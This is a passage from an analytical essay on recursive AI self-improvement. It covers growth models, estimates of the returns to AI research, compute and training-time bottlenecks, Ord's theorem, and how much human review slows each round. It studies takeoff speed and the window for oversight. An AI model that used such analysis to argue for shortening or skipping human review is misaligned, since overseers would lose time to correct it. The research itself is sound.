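If the AI also learns the last step but needs 20 days to do it, the lab can run without people at a twentieth of its normal speed, which Cotra calls "adequacy". Once the AI needs less than ten days, losing the people would slow the lab less than losing the AI would. Cotra calls this "parity", and it is probably the closest thing to Bostrom's crossover that one could measure by removing each side in turn. To meet the 25% definition, the AI has to do the last step in under 32 hours. When it needs less than a day, people only slow the lab down, which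 is "supremacy". AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can do no better than accept every move the computer suggests.

AI has made great progress on the lab's nine instant steps, but these steps affect only one of the four dates, parity. They affect it by making the loss of the AI a much bigger setback. The other three dates depend on the AI's worst step.

Amdahl's law also limits the speed-ups that forecasts can assume. If AI can't help with 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster, as *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out. The 2,000-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* forecasts for superintelligence would require AI to speed up all but about 72 seconds of each forty-hour week of work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025) argues on these grounds that the forecast is too aggressive, because AI research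 includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some are bound to be harder to automate than others.

The forecasters answer that AI can also reduce the amount of work needed. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. By Amdahl's law, research can then go at most twice as fast. But if AI also picks experiments that yield three times as much information, the lab can learn up to six times as much per month. This point is right as far as it goes, and the simple version of the argument leaves it out. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* replies that choosing excellent experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably learn late, and that better choices can't make up for every slow step.

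In the discussion under the post, its author accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the whole job, including the part it finds hardest, so no research step requires people. On this reading, Amdahl's law is a reason to expect the milestone later, because the AI can't reach it until its weakest skill is good enough, but the law has little bearing on how fast research goes afterward. Experiments would still take time to run on the chips, however good the researcher.

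### One project against the world

Hanson's objection to Bostrom concerns a different part of the equation, the effort from the rest of the world. In the 2014 review on Overcoming Bias, he asks how one small project could become better at improving software than everyone else put together. He argues that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can, and is also using improving software to do so. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that helps people outside the project nearly as much as people inside it. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them and would have less money to grow. Hanson had made the same case in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book.

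In the worked example, this would mean that outside effort doesn't stay at 100. If the effort from other projects' AI also doubles every six months and their discoveries reach everyone, no single system ever does most of its own improvement.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the crossover. Bostrom compares the system's own effort only with outside effort that goes into, or benefits, that system, and most of the world's researchers are working on something else. A system could therefore do most of the work of improving itself and still improve more slowly than its rivals. Hanson's argument weakens the case for the next step, from a system that does most of the work of improving itself to one that outpaces the rest of the world.

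Hanson also assumed that the project would start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. That assumption no longer fits the companies most likely to build self-improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. One company's AI could then outnumber all the human researchers in the field combined, though not the AI of rivals with as many chips.

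A company's main advantage over those rivals is time, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Suppose AI effort doubles every six months everywhere, and the leader keeps each new system to itself for six months. A rival's AI is then always half as productive as the leader's. Four rivals of the leader's size would together still get twice as much work from their AI as the leader does, and that ratio holds as long as the delay does. But if AI effort doubled every month, the same delay would make the leader's AI 64 times as productive as one rival's and 16 times as productive as all four combined. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if progress is steady and weaker the more progress accelerates.

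Bostrom gives another reason why a lead might grow. Followers can usually stay close by copying the leader's ideas, but once they fall far enough behind, they may lack the technology needed to use the leader's discoveries.

A reader commenting on Hanson's review argues that big changes often come from asking a new question rather than building more things. When Ignaz Semmelweis worked out that doctors were carrying disease between patients, handwashing reduced death rates without any new invention. The example is stronger than the commenter seems to realise, because much of the medical profession resisted the idea for decades while his own clinic benefited. A project could get ahead in the same way if others were slow to believe its results. But the commenter's other example, the shipping container, supports Hanson, because even that simple idea needed ports, ships and lorries around the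 world to make it profitable.

Even if Hanson is right about single projects, AI as a whole could come to do most of the work of improving AI. If five equal companies shared every discovery and AI did 90% of the research at each, any one company's AI would supply only 18% of the improvement in its own next model. The other 82% would come from the company's staff and the other four companies. None of the five systems would have reached Bostrom's crossover. A regulator who checked them one at a time would find that each still depended mostly on outside work, although people were doing only a tenth of the research.

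## Does progress speed up once AI does most of the research?

AI could do nine-tenths of the research at all five companies without progress getting any faster, because progress speeds up only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Suppose each split causes 0.95 further splits on average, and a neutron source outside the pile of uranium causes another 100 per round. The pile settles at 2,000 splits per round. Earlier splits cause 1,900 of these, or 95%, but the reaction doesn't grow, and it would die out without the source. If each split caused 1.05 others, the reaction would grow by 5% per round even without the source.

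In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the corresponding quantity for minds "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated its size as an open question. The analogy leaves out the important fact that research problems usually get harder to solve as research goes on, whereas uranium atoms don't get harder to split as the reaction continues.

### The standard model

Several recent models of self-improvement, as Ord explains, start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

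d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Duplicated work and poor coordination lower λ. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 24% if the number of researchers stays the same. A fixed human workforce therefore makes ever slower progress whenever β is above zero.

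Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Labour is then the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β). Better software enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by *A*^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by *A*^β. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

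Papers on this question define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Chan, Winter and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and theirs is 1.5. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so they give the same answer on whether progress accelerates. From here on, *r* means the ratio λ/β.

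To see how fast the acceleration is, start *A* at 1 and let *g* be the growth rate at the start. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the equation is d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^1.2, and the growth rate is *gA*^0.2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A*^0.2 has to reach 10, which means a 100,000-fold improvement in software. Solving the equation for time gives

*gt* = 5(1 − *A*^(−0.2)) = 5(1 − 0.1) = 4.5

so it takes 4.5/*g*. If efficiency triples in a year at the starting pace, *g* is about 1.1 and the answer is 4.1 years. The curve reaches infinity at 5/*g*, only about five months later.

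Swapping the two values changes the growth rate to *gA*^(−0.2), which falls as the software improves. The same 100,000-fold improvement then takes 45/*g*, ten times as long.

| λ | β | Time to a 100,000-fold improvement | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.1 years | 10 times the starting rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 years | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 41 years | A tenth of the starting rate |

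AI does all of the research in every row.

Acceleration is harder to reach if people still do part of the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add human labour to AI labour, as Bostrom did. If AI supplies a share *s* of the total, a 1% gain in efficiency adds only *s*% to the workforce, so progress accelerates only if *s*λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, AI has to supply more than two-thirds of the labour. At the crossover, where it supplies half, progress would still be slowing down unless the company kept hiring people or buying chips. In this model, the crossover and the start of acceleration coincide only if *r* is exactly 2.

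Because *A* measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. In the model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this is not true in general. If d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, for example, growth accelerates forever but *A* is finite on every date.

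### Estimates of the returns

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives the best-known estimates of *r* for AI research. Its three central estimates, based on historical data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, range from 1.2 to 1.9. All three are above the threshold of 1, but the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above it.

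Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the different people who published papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. The omission matters only if those fields grew at a different rate, and nobody knows whether they did. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

Chan, Winter and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, the estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

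The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. λ is usually included to account for researchers getting in each other's way, and Ord, like Whitfill and Wu, assumes it is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio *r* the same delays the tenfold speed-up only from 17 months to 23. The ratio matters far more. With λ = 1 and *r* = 1.1, it takes five and a half years to reach the tenfold speed-up.

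The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to hardware, and *r* would be lower without it. Most of them also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise *r*. They also treat researchers as interchangeable. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, a more capable AI adds more to research than the model allows. Economists have tested models of this type on industries that improve by a few percent a year, so applying them to a tenfold acceleration involves a lot of extrapolation.

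### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people do much of the work. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort, which they put at 1%, since both were roughly tripling every year
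- how much ability grows with efficiency, which is about 0.065 index points for each 1%
- how much research effort grows with ability, for which they have almost no direct evidence

The product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. This means each index point has to add at least 15% to research productivity, but the actual figure is unknown. A point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

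To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points behind and was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with AI, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The loop is therefore at about 60% of the strength it needs, and probably less, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high.

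That comparison is uncertain because the threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. With tenfold improvement and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which even today's loop would meet. With another estimate they cite, 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale, it rises to 18%. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and newer models probably add more per point.

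### Loops through money and hardware

A feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth by itself can still contribute to it in combination with other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in other fields more productive. For instance, better AI might design better chips, which would then run more AI. Higher output also funds more research, which creates a second kind of feedback. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere were enough to make growth infinite within six years.

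In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop supplies 0.6 of the required 1, loops that work through money would have to supply the remaining 0.4. Such loops already operate within individual companies, where better models bring in revenue that the company spends on chips. Their strength is harder to judge, because AI companies get most of their money from investors, who are paying for what they expect to happen. There is little sign yet of a strong loop in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

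These slower loops could eventually produce an explosion that software alone couldn't, but people would have more time to see it coming.

### Diminishing returns

Four things could keep the loop weak or stop it after it starts: diminishing returns, a shortage of compute or data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a fixed amount of time. Diminishing returns in other industries are evidence against an explosion. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers.

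But those industries couldn't produce their own researchers. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. After full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce by that much in months or years. This is a good reply, but it shows only that labour would grow very fast, not that it would grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. To judge that, we still have to rely on the uncertain estimates of *r*.

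Benthall argues that difficulty has to win in the end, at least for a system working on its own. The argument concerns prediction, which any intelligent system needs, and treats the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some prior beliefs and updates them on data. Such a system can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
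- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no way of knowing which are better without looking at data.
- It can get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that further improvement becomes prohibitively difficult for a system that only rewrites its own software, and that people worried about AI should watch who controls data and how they store it.

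The ceilings are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. Some are close. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level programs that run a model's calculations are 50% efficient, nobody can improve them by more than a factor of two. Other areas had plenty of room, and training a model to the level of GPT-2 became 700 times cheaper within seven years. An explosion could bring a few more 700-fold gains before hitting a ceiling and still be compatible with Benthall's argument. The point about prior beliefs is also weaker than it looks, because an AI system that designs its successor can use everything it has learned from data to decide what the successor should start with. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

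In the Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. He gives three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models can keep improving themselves, each model yields a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break these conditions, because the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more the agents repeat each other's work. Progress would then look, in retrospect, closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

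A λ below 1 describes this kind of repetition, so the standard model already includes it. In the worked example, doubling the workforce increased the pace by only 52%, but progress still accelerated because the difficulty of finding new ideas rose by even less. Growth can therefore be explosive even if the loop loses efficiency in every cycle. Lambert is right about the straight line only if the losses are large compared with the gains, and the essay would need numbers to show that they are.

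### Compute and data

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company gained a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, then without more compute, extra thinking adds less and less, and total research effort has a ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion after full automation requires λ > β if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

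Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. This suggests that compute and researchers can substitute for each other. Their estimate is 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

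They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, since small ones may not show what works at full size. As the biggest models grew, such experiments became more expensive even though compute got cheaper. Better algorithms don't help, because they stretch the compute for experiments and the compute for the main training run by the same proportion. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

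So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data can't show which version is right, and the data for the second version are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly a third of training compute, and they assumed the same ratio for every other company and year. The number of full-size experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. They warn that the result could be "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

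Even a real bottleneck may leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83, which means compute does limit progress. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. The pace couldn't rise further and would fall as ideas got harder to find, but software could improve a great deal before then.

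Davidson also came to think this case was too pessimistic. In the comments under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, and that a formula this restrictive would have made one of them a hard bottleneck by now. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute but less so for near-frontier experiments. The same distinction separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

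The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small training runs, and if AI could predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size, a company could do a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. But some improvements hardly show up in small tests. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes research by a team at the University of Chicago and reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

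Discovering such an improvement may not be enough, either. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company has more compute. If real algorithms worked even partly like this, the historical record would make a software-driven explosion look easier than it is.

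We could learn more from an experiment than from another analysis of old spending data. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. As cheaper alternatives, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

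Data could also run short. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Much of AI research allows the same approach, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, testing an idea may take months in a laboratory. A lack of data might therefore allow AI research to accelerate while limiting what AI can do in other fields.

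### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research while people still have to do some of it, but this limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both making AI labour more plentiful and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

How fast the human share of research tasks shrinks matters a lot. Suppose AI labour is so plentiful that people's work is the only limit, and people have to do 10% of the tasks. Research can then go ten times as fast as with people alone. If the next doubling of *A* cuts the human share to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times, but if it cuts the share only to 9.5%, the limit rises to just 10.5 times. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, progress would accelerate if the share kept halving with each doubling of *A*, and slow down if it kept shrinking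 by a twentieth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their broader model, where bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on how fast automation will advance for the hardest tasks.

Some critics think the hardest research tasks differ in kind from the rest. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that AI has improved mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that a computer can't check the choice of a hypothesis in this way. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research, and carried on with approaches that had obviously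 failed.

This is good evidence about those agents, and it explains why coding benchmarks can overstate the share of research that AI can do. It is weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, because AI's judgement has been improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

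Uneven ability could also produce a short burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total from $2 million to $1.01 million. Making it another 100 times cheaper saves less than $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. A company in a growth spurt could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then stop meeting it a few months later. The spurt would resume only if AI learned to improve the other process.

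### Slow steps

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. The most important is the training run, because a company can't use what it learns from the finished model until the run ends.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so they could get shorter as software improves. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Chan, Winter and colleagues think both approaches could help but don't know how much.

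More efficient training shortens the time to the next model only if the developer chooses to use it that way. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can produce the same model in nine days instead of three months, or spend the full three months on a much better one. Competition has tended to favour the better model. AI researchers might prefer many short runs, since they could use what they learned from each run in the next. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date, as in the worked example, only if the time for one round keeps shrinking towards zero. If rounds stopped getting shorter, growth could still accelerate, provided that each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

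## How short can each round of self-improvement become?

Equations that reach infinity on a finite date treat improvement as continuous, so any gain in AI instantly speeds up research. In practice, a company has to build, train and test a better system before that system can do research, so ability rises in steps. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. The howl also grows in steps, one for each trip the sound makes from speaker to microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth curve to describe the howl well, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

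Modelling growth in steps rather than continuously makes a large difference. Suppose ability *A* starts at 2 and each round adds *A*². It reaches 6 after one round, then 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and, after five rounds, more than 10 trillion. The matching continuous equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity halfway through the first round. Growth in steps is still much faster than exponential here. But if the generation time (the length of a round) is fixed, ability remains finite at any given date, because the company has finished a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount.

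### Ord's theorem

Rounds can also get shorter. Call the length of the *n*th round *T*ₙ and the gain from it Δ*A*ₙ. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The round times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up without limit.

If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and since each gain is finite, their total is finite too. If the gains add up to 50, for example, ability never rises more than 50 above its starting level, however many rounds there are. If the round times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and the total gain passes any given level before then.

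Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI running on those computers takes over the research. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

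Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3 years and 9 months in total, but each later one takes three months. Four years after the start, the computers are 32 times as fast as they were, instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then increases 16-fold every year.

The theorem is a poor guide to danger, as two of Ord's own examples show when we measure their rounds in years. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The round times have no finite total, so *A* never reaches infinity, but if *A* starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Here *A* reaches infinity after a century, but it gains only about 15 points in the first 14 years. Ord similarly notes that a tenfold speed-up doesn't change the shape of the curve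 but produces a decade of progress each year, which could be dangerously fast.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result with a smooth curve. They add a fixed delay to the standard model, so that today's research workforce consists of the systems that were ready three months ago. Discoveries made in the next three months can't enlarge the workforce during that time, so progress over the period is finite. The same argument applies to each three-month period that follows. With Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimates of λ and β, the model without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months. With the delay it never does, but the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold improvement after six months and a trillionfold improvement after a year.

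Their proof requires a delay before each improvement is put to use, but a company can use some improvements almost at once, such as a better harness for its agents. Ord answers that these very quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its own harness would probably make some gains before running out, because the underlying model would stay the same. That seems right for harnesses, though the argument is weaker for quick changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning.

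### What keeps rounds long

How long a round takes depends mostly on what a company has to train or build. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares three loops:

| Loop | What has to happen before a gain feeds back | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months, but much less for fine-tuning and similar changes |
| Chip design | Fitting the new technology into factories and making a stock of chips | Many months |
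| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

Faster thinking helps the hardware loops less. Experts told Forethought that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the following year. Hardware rounds may also get longer as the industry grows. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to get new computing capacity running. If past growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but on this estimate it would arrive around 2035.

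Epoch AI found in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expected runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in 2027, because a developer who starts a run is committed to the methods available at the time. If the run lasts too long, a competitor who starts later with better algorithms and chips can finish with a better model.

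By the same reasoning, training runs should get shorter if progress speeds up. In a simple version of the trade-off, the best length for a run is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware by 35%, that comes to 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's estimate. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, tripling about every five weeks, the best length would be about one month. Competition has favoured long runs so far, but it could then start to favour short ones.

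This formula sets no minimum time for a round, but real training has one. A training run is a long series of adjustments, each dependent on the one before, so a thousand times as many chips won't make it a thousand times shorter. Testing also takes time, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs among the things that could hold back long-term growth.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company must use one doubling to halve the length of training runs instead of improving the model. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer.

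But this assumes that companies shorten their training runs steadily as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a case in which full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. With one set of parameters, the model reached infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day runs reduced the 16 months to 10. These models reach infinity because they put no lower limit on the delay. The length of training runs when AI takes over the research could therefore determine whether people have a few months to respond or more than a year.

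More researchers can't make up for slow rounds. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, if feedback can multiply a small gain by at most 1.5 per round, six-month rounds limit its growth to 2.25-fold in a year, even with unlimited research effort. Three-month rounds raise that limit to about fivefold.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

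1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Ability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. Gains shrink as the systems approach some ceiling, and the curve flattens.

If each round makes AI 20% better, yearly rounds give 20% growth a year, and monthly rounds give nearly ninefold growth a year. So phase 3 could be extremely fast, even though a plot of the growth rate would look flat. The sequence of phases also depends on each round producing the same percentage gain, which Ord finds quite plausible but doesn't try to establish. If the percentage kept rising, growth would skip phase 3.

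Ord gives several reasons why an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence, although some writers assume it would reach them and produce a practically omniscient system. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm. Training data lack much of what people know but have never put into words. The first system may have a weakness that none of its successors can overcome, or the systems may become too complex to improve. Energy and materials are also limited, since the solar system has only one star.

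Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game from a bad enough position. These limits don't establish where the ceiling on intelligence is. It could be far below the physical limits and still far above any human, and two companies that started from different systems might end up at different levels of capability. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

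### Reading the growth curve

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li and colleagues recount. That date has now passed. Ord's theorem implies that the prediction could never have come true, because human generations can't become arbitrarily short. But the curve had fitted the data well, and no one could have found the problem from the population figures alone.

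Ord warns that AI data have the same weakness. Whether a process explodes depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Suppose AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. These figures are consistent with an explosion, but also with a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. In that case, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year but would stay finite forever. Ord still counts accelerating growth as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how far and how fast generation times can fall.

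The choice of measure can also mislead. A system's average time between failures goes to infinity when it stops making mistakes on the tested tasks, even though it may still be unable to do anything harder. Ord thinks METR's "time horizon", which tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, has a similar flaw.

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. This observer sees every advance as it happens and already knows the starting pace and how much each advance would speed it up. If each advance raises the efficiency of AI software by 1%, the observer needs 130 advances to keep the chance of error to 5%. That takes about 6.6 months and leaves 10 months before the model reaches infinity. If each advance doubles efficiency, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17 months and leave less than two months. The time remaining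 would be different in practice because these figures come from the model without a delay. No real observer would have such good information, either.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models learn from checkable answers. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow progress, because there is no direct evidence on this. An advantage of both proposals is that companies already know when each of their runs began and ended, whereas the returns to research effort are very hard to estimate.

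A single figure for the length of a round could mislead, though, because a company might update its harness daily, fine-tune its models monthly and pretrain a new one twice a year. Even for full models, Forethought estimated that a training run took about three months in early 2025, while leading releases were one to two years apart. A regulator would have to specify which kind of round it meant.

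### What review costs per round

The shorter each round of self-improvement is, the more human oversight slows progress. For example, a hypothetical company has people spend two weeks reviewing each new system before that system may work on its successor. Each round makes AI 10% better.

| Length of round | Length with review | Added time | Growth in a year without review | Growth in a year with review |
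|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 26 weeks | 8% | 1.23 times | 1.21 times |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 100% | 12 times | 3.5 times |

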